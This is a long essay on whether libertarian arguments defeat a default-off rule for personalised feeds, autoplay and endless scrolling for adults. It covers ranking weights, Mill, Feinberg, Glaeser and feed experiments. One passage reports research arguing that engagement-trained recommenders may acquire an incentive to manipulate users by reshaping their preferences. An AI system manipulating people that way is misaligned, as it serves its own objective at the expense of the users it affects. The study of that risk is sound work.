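# The libertarian case against regulating adults' choice of platforms, and the claim that recommender systems manipulate

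## What has to be decided, and how a feed is ranked

A recommender system is software that picks and orders what each user of an online service sees, using predictions of how that user will respond. Recommender systems produce the Facebook feed, YouTube's suggestions, TikTok's For You page and the main timeline on X, formerly Twitter. Most use engagement optimisation, which means ranking content by predicted clicks, viewing time, comments and similar behaviour.

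Many people enjoy their feeds, but many others think feeds waste their time or their neighbours' time, and lawmakers have begun to propose rules. Libertarians object to rules that restrict adults, because they want the state to leave peaceful people to run their own lives. They hold that an adult who harms nobody else may spend the evening on any feed he or she likes, however foolish it looks to others. Critics answer that a company that ranks content to hold attention already influences that adult's choices, and may be manipulating them, so the choice is not necessarily free just because the state stays out.

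Somebody eventually has to draft, vote on or strike down a particular rule, and rules on platforms differ so much that a verdict on "regulation" in general is of little use. One fairly mild rule makes a good test of the arguments:

> For adults, personalised ranking, autoplay and endless scrolling are off by default. Any adult may switch them on.

A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, and endless scrolling keeps loading posts so the page never ends. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (Withrow and Weissmann, 2025) describes X's two main feeds. "Following" shows posts from accounts the user follows, and "For You" adds algorithmic recommendations. The app opens on For You, according to the TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.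 Under the test rule it would open on Following, and anyone who preferred For You could turn it back on.

A platform that switches off personalised ranking still has to put posts in some order. The usual choice is newest first, which is also an algorithm, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Instagram reported that by 2016, before it replaced this order with ranking, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. TikTok has no obvious feed to fall back on, because following accounts matters much less there.

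### From millions of posts to one screen

The details vary by company, but the general process is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, assembled it from company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same sequence of steps on each platform they studied. X (2026) describes a similar sequence in the notes to its published code.

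1. **Gather candidates.** Automated filters take out material that the law or the platform's policies forbid. A quick, rough selection then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500. X draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows, and on a search of everyone else's posts for ones that match the user's past behaviour.
2. **Predict responses.** For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates the chance that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. X's notes list fifteen such predictions, including the chance that the user will block the author or report the post.
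3. **Compute a score.** The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, a number that says how much that response counts, and adds up the results.
4. **Sort.** The highest score goes first, after some adjustments. X marks down repeated posts by one author, for instance, to keep a single account from filling the screen.
5. **Retrain.** What users did with the posts they saw becomes data for the next version of the model.

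The predictions in the second step rest mainly on how similar users responded to similar posts. Narayanan calculates in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million videos. Predictions about any one person are still poor. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan thinks the systems are powerful in the aggregate, because they are good at finding what will hold the attention of many people and at matching niche material to the few who want it.

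### Changing one number

The third step is where the company's own judgement enters most visibly, and a small example shows how. Suppose a feed has room for one post at the top and two candidates for the place. The model expects the following from one user (the chances are far higher than typical real ones, to keep the sums readable):

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected minutes of viewing |
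|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.5 |

Post A might be a friend's holiday photograph and post B an argument about parking. Let a like and a comment each have a weight of 1, and a minute of viewing a weight of 0.1. Then:

- A scores (1 × 0.30) + (1 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 1.0) = 0.41
- B scores (1 × 0.10) + (1 × 0.08) + (0.1 × 1.5) = 0.33

The photograph wins. Now the company decides that comments are worth more and raises their weight to 5:

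- A scores 0.30 + (5 × 0.01) + 0.10 = 0.45
- B scores 0.10 + (5 × 0.08) + 0.15 = 0.65

The argument now ranks first, because the order flips once the comment weight passes about 2.1. The user and every prediction are the same as before, and somebody at the company has edited one number. So "the feed shows people what they want" is at best incomplete, because the two orderings differ only in how much the company chose to count each of the user's predicted responses.

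Real companies make changes this large. In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula that gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, so a 0.01 chance of a reshare counted as much as post A's 0.30 chance of a like. The company found in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. It left the weight on comments high. Narayanan thinks this probably rewarded divisive posts, since those draw comments, but he infers this from the weights and has not measured the effect.

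X released its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report in the Russian trade press, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. On likes and replies alone, those weights would put post B ahead of post A by 0.45 to 0.20. The weights multiply predicted chances, not counts of what people have done, so many readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would subtract a little under half of what the like term adds.

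Outsiders cannot confirm that the live service runs the published code, as several Slashdot readers objected. The weights also change. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, a user named Mick reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December. A law that specified particular weights would soon be out of date.

### Why engagement, and what retraining adds

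Engagement helps software decide which post to show a person at a given moment, because the system can immediately record whether the person responds to nearly every post shown. A company may also care about revenue, reputation and whether its users are glad they came, but these don't help the software make that decision. Companies also have a commercial reason to use engagement. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those figures represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Still, engagement is never the whole formula. Thorburn and colleagues note that real platforms add other terms, such as penalties for items that look like low-quality news.

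Retraining the model creates a feedback loop. Once post B is on top, more people see posts like it, and some of them comment. The next model is then trained on plenty of data about who joins arguments over parking, and less about who would have liked the photograph. This can happen without any engineer knowing that quarrels hold attention, let alone why.

The critics' deeper worry is that a system in this loop could raise its future scores by changing people, for instance by making their behaviour more predictable, as well as by getting better at predicting them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that training can create an incentive to do this without any designer intending it. The danger grows with the time span over which the system maximises engagement, since nobody forms a habit from a single recommendation. The researchers add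 that a system with such an incentive may never act on it, for instance because it has had too little data or training.

### What a state can do, and to whom

Withrow and Weissmann, who oppose most of the American proposals, sort them into design rules, liability for algorithmic recommendations, and transparency mandates. Dividing design rules further and adding outright bans on access helps in judging a claim about liberty, because the options differ in how much choice they leave users.

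| Kind of rule | What it demands | Whom it binds | What the adult can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company publishes how it ranks | The company | Everything, as before |
| Off switch | The company offers a feed without personalised ranking | The company | Everything, with one more option |
| Changed default | The company starts every adult with the feature off | The company, though the user has to act to get the feature back | Everything, after changing a setting |
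| Ban on a feature | The company removes, say, autoplay for everyone | The company in law, the user in effect | Use the service without the feature |
| Liability | The company pays for harm that its ranking causes | The company, after the event | Use whatever the company still thinks worth the risk |
| Ban on access | The user stays away, or the company turns the user away | The user, directly or through the company | Nothing on that service |

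The test rule is a changed default. Only the last row binds users directly, but the other five can also limit personal liberty. A ban on autoplay applies to companies, but it also takes autoplay away from people who liked it. Liability can have a similar effect indirectly. When California's legislature passed a bill that would have made platforms liable for some of what their algorithms deliver, free-speech advocates warned that companies would protect themselves by taking down large amounts of lawful speech. The governor vetoed the bill. Even a default can restrict users if the alternative is bad enough. Withrow and Weissmann criticize a 2021 Senate bill on these grounds. It would have required a feed that doesn't use most personal data, and they argue that a hiking app that cannot suggest nearby trails is "less useful, not safer".

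### Why adults are a separate case

Rules for children have moved faster than rules for adults in at least one respect. DiResta and Kramer (2026) report in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta agreed to a set of new features and settings for teenagers when facing the attorneys general of almost all US states. They take this as a sign that the apps are easier to change than Meta had long maintained. The same inference applies to adults, because software that can turn a feature off by default for a sixteen-year-old can do so for a forty-year-old. However, the justification for the rules for teenagers does not extend to adults as easily.

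Law and most moral theory treat adults, but not yet children, as the proper judges of their own interests. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic source for the libertarian side, explicitly excludes children from its principle. Parents also have some authority over a child's choices. A state that limits a thirteen-year-old's feed therefore joins or overrules other people who decide on the child's behalf, while a state that limits an adult's feed overrules the only person entitled to decide.

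The line between minors and adults settles who decides, even though some sixteen-year-olds manage their phones better than their parents do. It does not measure self-control, so proof that many adults scroll more than they meant to does not justify treating them as minors. A state that wants to protect adults from their own use of a feed must argue either that the choice is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own, which is soft paternalism, or that the state may override a voluntary choice for the person's good, which is hard paternalism. Hard paternalism is much more difficult to defend to a libertarian.

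Evidence about teenagers therefore supports the test rule only if the same effect appears in adults and is the sort that justifies interfering with an adult. Rules meant only for minors can also affect adults, because a platform that must treat the two groups differently has to tell them apart, and may ask adults to prove their age.

### The questions, in order

Whether the test rule is justified depends on eight questions. Their order matters because the answer to an early question can make a later one unnecessary. For example, if platforms merely passed on what people asked for, there would be little basis for the charge of manipulation.

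1. What does the libertarian claim protect, and on what premises?
2. Is the platform a neutral channel, meaning a service that passes on what users ask for without pursuing an aim of its own in what they see?
3. Which influences count as manipulation, as opposed to plain persuasion or coercion, and does ranking for engagement belong among them?
4. If a platform has shaped what someone wants, is the want still that person's own?
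5. Do adults in fact want the use they make of platforms?
6. Would manipulation, if it occurs, defeat the claim to be left alone?
7. Does the rule restrict anyone's speech?
8. Which remedy fits the problem that the earlier answers have identified?

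## State the libertarian case in full

The libertarian case for leaving adults' feeds alone has four premises.

1. Rights. The state may not restrict what an adult does for the adult's own good, provided the conduct harms nobody else. Mill argues for this in *On Liberty*, and the philosopher Robert Nozick defends a stricter version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).
2. Knowledge. An outsider cannot tell the hours someone wasted on a feed from the hours that person enjoyed. The general idea comes from Friedrich Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), and the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman turn it against paternalism in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020).
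3. Incentives. Officials make mistakes too, and they bear less of the cost than the person whose life they get wrong. The economist Edward Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, builds this argument from three small models.
4. Alternatives. Adults who dislike a feed can leave it, move to a competitor, listen to their friends or set limits for themselves. Withrow and Weissmann rely on this point in their study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

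The conclusion is that the state should let adults use whatever feeds they like.

Mill's argument depends more on the other premises than Nozick's does. Mill bases his argument on utility rather than abstract right, and by utility he means people's permanent interests as beings who can improve. He also thinks that choosing one's own way of life is part of living well, but he would have much less reason to oppose interference if outsiders usually knew better and officials were usually careful. Nozick starts from rights, so his argument would hold even if people were shown to misjudge their own interests.

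### Rights over one's own time

Mill writes, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." The liberty he defends includes tastes and pursuits that others consider foolish. They may argue with an adult, plead with him or warn him, but they may not compel him. Mill's principle therefore permits a public campaign against late-night scrolling but rules out a curfew on adults' phones.

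One objection is that scrolling also affects other people, since children get less attention and colleagues pick up the work. Mill accepts that people who harm themselves can also harm others, but he argues that the law should punish the breach of a definite duty, not its cause. Nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, he says, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. By the same reasoning, an employer may discipline a security guard who watches videos through a shift, and the state may act against a parent who neglects a child, whatever the parent was doing instead. When the harm breaches no definite duty, Mill thinks society can tolerate it for the sake of freedom.

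That answer works well for lost time, but less well for the effect of one person's use on other people's feeds, since each comment helps train the model that ranks posts for everyone else. A lawmaker who regulates ranking because it spreads dangerous falsehoods is justifying the rule by harm to others, and doesn't have to dispute the libertarian's first premise.

Nozick's state is smaller than Mill's. It protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts, and it may not forbid an activity for people's own good. Libertarians often explain such limits by self-ownership, the idea that people have the same sort of rights over their bodies and abilities that owners have over property. Sémanne (2025), in *State Primary Socialization Indoctrination*, applies the economist Murray Rothbard's version to social media rules, though mainly to rules for the young.

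Mill's and Nozick's versions differ in how they treat the company. For Mill, trade is a social act, so a seller cannot use the principle of individual liberty to escape regulation. He objects to laws that make a product hard to get because they restrict the buyer. A follower of Mill therefore has to ask what users lose under the test rule. A follower of Nozick can object even if users lose nothing, because the rule wrongs the platform's owners by limiting what they may offer to willing adults.

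Critics who believe feeds trap their users may instead cite Mill's argument that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, since that would use freedom to abolish freedom. (Nozick accepted that a free system would allow such a sale.) Mill adds that this reasoning applies more widely. But someone who spends an evening watching videos can still choose to do something else the next evening, so the comparison needs evidence that heavy use destroys the ability to stop.

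### What an outsider cannot see

Hayek argued against central planning that an economy depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which customer can wait, and that this knowledge is scattered among millions of people who could never pass all of it on to a planner. Much the same is true of how people spend their evenings. A nurse who watches two hours of cooking videos after a night shift may be resting in the best way available to her, while her neighbour watches the same videos to avoid doing a tax return, and the platform's records of the two could be identical. Mill had already said that the most ordinary man or woman knows his or her own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can, and that society's interference has to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the individual case.

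Rizzo and Whitman direct the argument at behavioural economists, who have catalogued many ways in which people choose inconsistently and who often propose policies to correct them. Rizzo and Whitman reply that a planner needs to know a great deal to correct a choice. Suppose someone plans at breakfast to stop scrolling at ten that night and is still scrolling at midnight. The inconsistency alone doesn't show which preference is the true one, so calling the breakfast preference true is a value judgement. The planner must also know how large the mistake is and what the person already does about it. If she leaves her phone in the kitchen on weeknights, a rule designed for people with no defences will overcorrect. People also differ, so a rule that suits the average user can be wrong for most users.

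Predictions about feeds have gone wrong in this way. Withrow and Weissmann cite an experiment in which users who switched to newest-first order became more likely to click on partisan news sources. Many critics had expected people to see less partisan material if platforms went back to that order.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the classic reply to Mill in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He argued that people often choose without thinking about the consequences, follow a passing desire, or give in to an inner compulsion or to pressure too subtle to prove in court. Even someone who knows more about her own life than any official may fail to use that knowledge late at night. Hart was right that users can be wrong, but this doesn't show that anyone else could tell when they are.

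A more damaging objection here is that the knowledge premise is much weaker against a default than against a ban. A ban replaces the nurse's judgement with the legislator's, whereas she can change a default using what she knows about herself. Every app also needs some default setting, and the company chose the present one without knowing about her night shift either. Libertarians can answer that a company loses customers if it chooses badly, while a legislature may not notice its mistake for years. The strength of this answer depends on incentives and on how easily users can leave.

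### Officials make mistakes too

Glaeser accepts nearly everything behavioural economists say about human error, but argues that it supports limited government, because officials and voters make errors too and have weaker reasons to correct them.

His first model compares a person deciding for herself with an official deciding for her. In an invented example, an activity gives a person a benefit of 22 and does her a harm of 30, say in lost sleep, but at first she thinks the harm is equally likely to be 30 or 10. Her average estimate is 20, so if she looks no further she goes ahead and loses 8. Finding out the truth would save her 8 if the harm is 30 and nothing if it is 10, so the expected value of knowing is half of 8, or 4. She will put effort into finding out until the burden of a little more effort equals its expected benefit.

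Glaeser writes B for the benefit, C for the average guess at the cost and ε for how far the truth may lie from that guess. K is the cost of the effort needed to learn the truth with a given probability, and K′ is the cost of raising that probability slightly. P is the person's chance of learning the truth and π is the official's. Then:

- the person stops where K′(P) = ½(C + ε − B)
- the official stops where K′(π) = β × ½(C + ε − B)

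β, which is less than 1, measures how much the official cares about the person's welfare compared with how much she does. If K′(P) is 5P, she learns the truth with probability 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, while an official who cares half as much (β = 0.5) learns it with probability 0.4. If ε rises from 10 to 11, these probabilities become 0.9 and 0.45, so the gap grows as the possible mistake gets bigger. Glaeser shows that the gap grows in this way under fairly general conditions, though not all.

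In the second model, the error comes from a firm that profits when people take up the activity. Glaeser assumes that a firm can persuade one official for less money than it can persuade millions of consumers. As evidence, he notes that American lobbyists spent $1.56 billion in 2000, while the drug company Pfizer alone spent $2.96 billion on advertising in one year. The third model concerns voters. Someone with a 5% chance of deciding an election, which is unrealistically high, has only a twentieth as much reason to study the issue as someone choosing for herself.

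Public-choice economists, who study politics by assuming that officials and voters pursue their own interests, also warn about capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. A large platform could lobby for a definition of "personalised ranking" that its own app already meets and a new rival's does not. Legislators can also burden small firms without lobbying. The 2021 Senate bill that Withrow and Weissmann criticize would have covered even small platforms such as Truth Social.

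Glaeser calls the models far from definitive. Governments can research a question once and share the answer with everyone, and a divided government is harder to buy. Some paternalism also seems to have worked. Americans smoked an average of 7.6 cigarettes a day in 1963, just before the Surgeon General's report on smoking, and 3.6 in 2004.

Two of Glaeser's assumptions fit platforms badly. The first is that persuading many consumers costs more than persuading one official. A drug company has to buy its audience, but a platform already has one, and can change what all its users see by changing a single weight in its recommender. If influencing a million users costs no more than influencing one official, the second model gives private choice no advantage. Glaeser's general rule is that errors grow when suppliers have strong incentives and cheap means of persuasion, and a company that sells attention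 has both.

The second is that people go wrong only through false beliefs. Many people who complain about feeds knew they ought to stop. Glaeser sets such self-control problems aside in a footnote, saying the best response is always to make more self-control tools and contracts available. He doesn't count this as paternalism, because it adds to people's options. A libertarian can agree and still think the state should let others supply the tools.

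### Leaving, switching and setting limits

Mill thought sellers would serve buyers well if buyers were free to buy elsewhere. Withrow and Weissmann see this happening on social media. Strict moderation during the pandemic and the 2020 election created a market for Truth Social and Rumble, and Twitter's later changes sent many users to Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads. Bluesky also lets users add middleware, which is outside software that filters posts to their taste. Social norms can also discourage bad habits, since friends may mock a man who scrolls through dinner, and Mill wanted people to be much franker with one another about such faults.

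These examples show that users move when they are angry about what a platform allows or removes, but not that they can easily find a service that does less to keep them online. Someone who wants to spend twenty minutes a day on a platform is worth less to advertisers than someone who stays for two hours, so competition for advertising gives companies little reason to attract people who want to spend less time there. It is also hard to leave a platform when one's friends and local groups stay. A person can turn off autoplay on their own if the app has the setting, but moving a neighbourhood group to another network requires the other members to move too.

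Withrow and Weissmann concede that markets sometimes correct themselves more slowly than one would like. The fourth premise is empirical and may hold for one feature but fail for another. It is strong where an off switch already exists and keeps working after the app updates. If the company hides or resets the switch, the libertarian has to rely on the other three premises.

### When a choice is voluntary enough

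Hardly any libertarian defends every transaction between adults. When conduct affects others, Mill protects it only if they give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", and he allows society to intervene when competitors succeed by fraud, treachery or force. Nozick's minimal state exists partly to stop fraud.

Mill also assumes that the person choosing is competent and informed. If someone starts across a bridge that is known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. When there is only a risk, the officer should warn him and let him decide. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Engagement optimisation tends to select for absorption. Most people can still respond to interruptions while using a feed, and whether a feed ever absorbs people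 as deeply as Mill's exception requires is an empirical question.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg built these exceptions into a theory. He accepts soft paternalism, which for him includes delaying a dangerous choice long enough to find out whether it is voluntary, and he rejects hard paternalism. He also says that soft paternalism is not really paternalism.

His two-person case resembles the relationship between a platform and its user. B, drunk and badly informed, agrees to a very dangerous proposal from A. The state may stop A, because B has not truly consented and A would be wronging him. The next morning B is sober, hears all the facts and agrees again. Now the state must let them go ahead, even if the plan is still foolish.

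Feinberg considers whether ignorance, coercion, haste, fatigue, agitation, strong passion and neurosis make a choice less voluntary, and finds that each matters in some settings but none in all. A man with a headache can choose voluntarily to take an aspirin. A prisoner who joins a risky medical experiment to shorten his sentence may consent voluntarily if we take prison life as given, but not if the staff drugged him, threatened him with a beating, lied about the danger or planted the idea under hypnosis. Since hardly any choice would meet every condition, Feinberg asks whether it is voluntary *enough*, and sets a higher standard when the possible harm is larger, more likely or irrevocable. If your friend mistakes cherry jam for strawberry, you may tell him but not grab his arm. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, you should stop him and find out whether he knows.

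By that standard, an evening on a feed is much closer to jam, and even a fairly impulsive choice to keep scrolling is voluntary enough. Years of short nights are a more serious harm and call for a higher standard. Feinberg also discusses the decision to start taking an addictive drug. That decision is not voluntary enough if the person doesn't know the drug is addictive, but someone who knows, and has properly taken in what addiction is like, must be free to start. If certain features of a feed turned out to be addictive in anything like this sense, soft paternalism would support making sure adults knew it before they began, but not banning the features for adults who knew.

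Manipulation could matter here on the libertarian's own terms. If it is close enough to deceit, the exception for fraud covers it. If not, it could still make a choice less voluntary, as hypnosis does in Feinberg's prison. Manipulation would also weaken the knowledge premise. Mill treats a voluntary choice as evidence that the person finds the thing chosen desirable, or at least endurable, and a choice steered by somebody else is poorer evidence of that. Sunstein (2015) similarly argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that the central objection to manipulation derives from a version of Mill's harm principle, because manipulated choices may serve the manipulator's welfare instead of the chooser's.

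Other critics think Feinberg's limit restricts the state too much. The philosopher Richard Arneson, for instance, argues that hard paternalism is sometimes justified. A lawmaker who agrees with him can justify a rule without showing manipulation, but should then say openly that the rule overrides people's voluntary choices.

### Does prediction take freedom away?

Some libertarians deny that feeds and targeted advertisements interfere with choice. David Gordon argues this in *Social Media’s Algorithms Aren’t Really Controlling You*, a Mises Wire reply to Senator Josh Hawley's book *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021). Hawley says that algorithms use masses of personal data to predict what people will buy, as part of a business of addiction and manipulation.

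Gordon's main point is that if someone correctly predicts you will do something, it follows that you will do it, but not that you had to. For example, he predicts that his readers won't smash their computer screens. They don't, because they don't want to, and nothing would have stopped them if they had. He also says that people suffer no withdrawal symptoms when they don't buy what an algorithm predicted, and that advertisers who use such data offer people things they already want. He doesn't consider this manipulation, which in his view would mean creating desires that people did not have before.

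The logical point is correct, and it refutes the idea that a company controls people merely by forecasting their behavior well. Forecasts about individuals are also mostly poor, as the figures on recommended posts show. But a recommender system acts on its forecasts. It predicts how a user will respond to the holiday photograph and to the argument about parking, and the company's weights then determine which post the user sees. The user remains free to ignore either one. The charge of manipulation concerns how the company uses the forecasts, so an argument about the forecasts alone cannot answer it.

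Gordon applies the wrong test for withdrawal. He reports that Hawley thinks people are addicted to *using* Facebook and YouTube, but Gordon tests whether they feel bad when they don't buy the products advertised there. Someone could ignore every advertisement and still be unable to stop using the platform. Critics also dispute that feeds only serve wants people already have, and Hayek would have added that a want can be one's own even if other people helped to form it. Gordon leaves open whether users consented to the collection of their data, and thinks there is a reasonable case that they did not.

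### Who would change their minds

People who agree that adults should be left alone may disagree about what would justify an exception. Gordon writes for an institute devoted to Rothbard's tradition, and Sémanne argues from the same tradition for voluntary solutions rather than mandates. Someone who holds that view on principle would reject the test rule even if a good trial showed that the rule made most users happier.

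Others reach the same view for reasons that evidence could overturn. Glaeser agrees that the merits of any particular policy are an empirical matter, although the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine printed a shorter version of his essay. Withrow and Weissmann argue mainly from free speech and the usefulness of personalised services. Demsas (2025), in *I could watch TikTok for 10 hours a day*, reports days of more than ten hours on the app and still doubts that this is a policy problem, but is open to some of the proposals. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a left-leaning advocacy group, writes in Purser and Wertheimer (2025), *Mad Libs*, that adults should stay free to waste their time, but supports limits on minors' feeds.

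### The case against the test rule

Under the test rule, adults who like personalised ranking, autoplay or endless scrolling would have to turn them on, just as adults who dislike these features now have to turn them off where the app allows it. The libertarian objection therefore has to be about more than the effort of changing a setting.

Both sides can draw on Mill. He condemns limits on the number of beer houses because they inconvenience everyone when only a few would drink too much, and because they treat grown workers as children. He also says that a tax meant only to make drink harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree. By that reasoning, even a small deliberate nuisance needs the same justification as a ban. But a few pages earlier, Mill calls the dealers' interest in promoting excess "a real evil" and says that it justifies restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise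 infringe liberty. He also presents, without finally endorsing, an argument for keeping people's choices as free as possible from those who stimulate their inclinations for profit. A platform that earns more the longer people stay has the same interest in excess as the dealers. Mill's text therefore leaves room for the rule, as long as it restrains the company's influence and leaves the user's access nearly intact.

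Glaeser opposes even policies that leave every option open, including default rules. (He calls such policies soft paternalism, a term Feinberg uses differently.) Several of his reasons apply mainly to campaigns that change what people believe. For example, anti-smoking messages make smokers feel ashamed, and voters find it hard to monitor what officials say. A default is a public rule that anyone can check, and it need not shame anybody. But his worry about escalation also applies to defaults. Warnings on cigarette packets came first, and heavier taxes and regulation followed as opinion turned against smoking. Similarly, a legislature that has turned autoplay off by default for adults may find it easier to ban it later.

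Feinberg's theory supports the rule more than the others do. A default that waits for a decision is a little like waiting until B is sober, because the user decides before the videos start and the state then does not interfere. But Feinberg allows suspicion of a whole class of acts mainly when people rarely choose them voluntarily, and nobody has shown that people rarely watch videos voluntarily. He also argues that a law is not paternalistic if it helps most people get something they already want and cannot arrange alone, even if a minority objects. His example is the ban on duelling, since a man who refused a challenge on his own lost his honour. Autoplay differs from duelling wherever users can turn it off on their own.

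The reason for passing the rule therefore matters as much as its wording. A legislator who votes for it because scrolling is a poor way to spend an evening is making a judgement that the libertarian says the state has no right to make, even if users can reverse the setting. Mill and Feinberg could accept a different reason, that the company's methods leave the choice less than voluntary, but the legislator would have to prove that they do.

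## Check whether the platform is a neutral channel

A legislator who wants to prove that recommender systems manipulate users will probably begin by arguing that a feed does more than pass on what people ask for. A telephone company connects whatever number the caller dials and has no stake in what the two people say. If feeds worked the same way, the only people influencing a user would be the ones whose posts she chose to read.

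Early feeds were closer to a neutral channel. Facebook's News Feed showed friends' posts in chronological order when it began in 2006, according to Reason's *In Defense of Algorithms*. A plaintiff's lawyer argues in The Argument's *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco* that social media companies have since turned from passive hosts into active curators, with software that learns to keep people in the app much as a chess program learns to win. Libertarians can reply that no feed was ever neutral, and that newspapers and shops aren't either. The two sides disagree partly because "neutral" can mean several things.

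### Three meanings of "neutral"

Calling a platform neutral can mean that it treats all content alike, that it has no aim apart from the user's, or that the user controls it. A service can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a spam filter treats messages unequally, but it does so on behalf of the inbox's owner.

Every ranked feed puts some posts above others, so people who complain of bias usually want something narrower than equal treatment of all content, such as equal treatment of political views. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would have seen in each of X's two feeds in 2023. Compared with newest-first order, the algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. Posts from political activists became 27%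 more common, and posts from news organisations 58% less common. The political difference could come from the owner's preferences or just from what draws responses, and these figures can't separate the two. An earlier study had already found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content on Twitter, well before Elon Musk bought the company.

Users only partly control a ranked feed. They can choose whom to follow, block people and, on X, switch tabs, but they can't set the ranking weights and may not notice when somebody else changes the order. In an experiment by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, many participants' X feeds were rearranged for a week, and 74% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's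 feed around the 2020 US election, according to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024). The public doesn't know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did.

An engagement-ranked feed is also designed to get responses, an aim separate from the user's own. This failure of neutrality matters most here because it concerns whose purposes the ranking serves.

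| | Treats content alike? | Free of any aim of its own in what people see? | Under the user's control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newspaper | No | No | Only through the choice of paper |
| Newest-first feed | No, frequent posters get more space | The order is, though the company still has aims | Mostly, through the choice of accounts |
| Engagement-ranked feed | No | No | In part |

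### When advertisers pay for attention

A company can have its own aim and still serve its customers well. A baker, for example, makes money by selling people the bread they want. Feeds differ because the user usually pays nothing, and the advertiser pays for the user's attention.

Suppose someone gets 20 units of benefit from her first minute of watching videos, and one unit less from each minute after that. The twenty-first minute is worth nothing to her, and later minutes leave her worse off because she loses sleep. The platform earns the same amount from advertisers for every minute. For the first twenty minutes, she and the platform both benefit from good videos. If she stops there, she is 210 units better off. If she continues to forty minutes, she is only 20 units better off, but the platform has earned twice as much. Training a recommender system on session length would reward it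 more for the longer session, even if nobody at the company wished her any harm.

The example ignores what users do later. A user who regrets too many evenings may delete the app, so a company that thinks about next year's revenue has some reason to care about regret. How much reason depends on whether people who regret their use leave. Charging a subscription would weaken the conflict but might not remove it, since a company may expect heavy viewers to renew more often. Netflix, which is best known for selling subscriptions, is The Argument's example of software that treats time in the app as a reward.

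*A Comparative Survey Of Algorithmic Feed Recommendation System Designs*, by Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, describes social media feeds as designed to maximise usage rather than relevance. Frances Haugen is a former Facebook product manager who testified against the company in Congress, so she has inside knowledge but is hardly disinterested. The same caution applies to other employees, some of whom claim, as Bagchi and colleagues report, that Facebook later dropped its emergency safeguards of 2020 for the sake of growth. If they are right, the company had a feed that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news people saw and gave it up for commercial reasons.

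Economists Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024) also studied the conflict in theory in *Feed for good?*, using a mathematical model of a platform where people learn from one another. In the model, the engagement-maximising algorithm relies too heavily on similarities between users and locks them into echo chambers, and as the platform grows very large they stop learning from it. Actual feeds seem less one-sided. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that 21% of American adult users got more than three quarters of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. Still, the typical user saw more than three times as much from like-minded sources as from the other side.

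The feed may still serve users well, just as a financial adviser on commission may still recommend the best fund. But clients who know about the commission have a reason to check the advice, and users have the same reason to check how ranking affects them.

### Experiments that changed the ranking

Researchers have mostly checked for political effects, by changing the feeds of randomly chosen adults and comparing them with a control group.

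Gauthier and colleagues recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people finished. The results depended on which feed people had used before the study. Among the 1,206 who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one ended up with views on policy and current events that were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those of people who stayed. A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

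Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to newest-first order had no significant effect on political views. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other.

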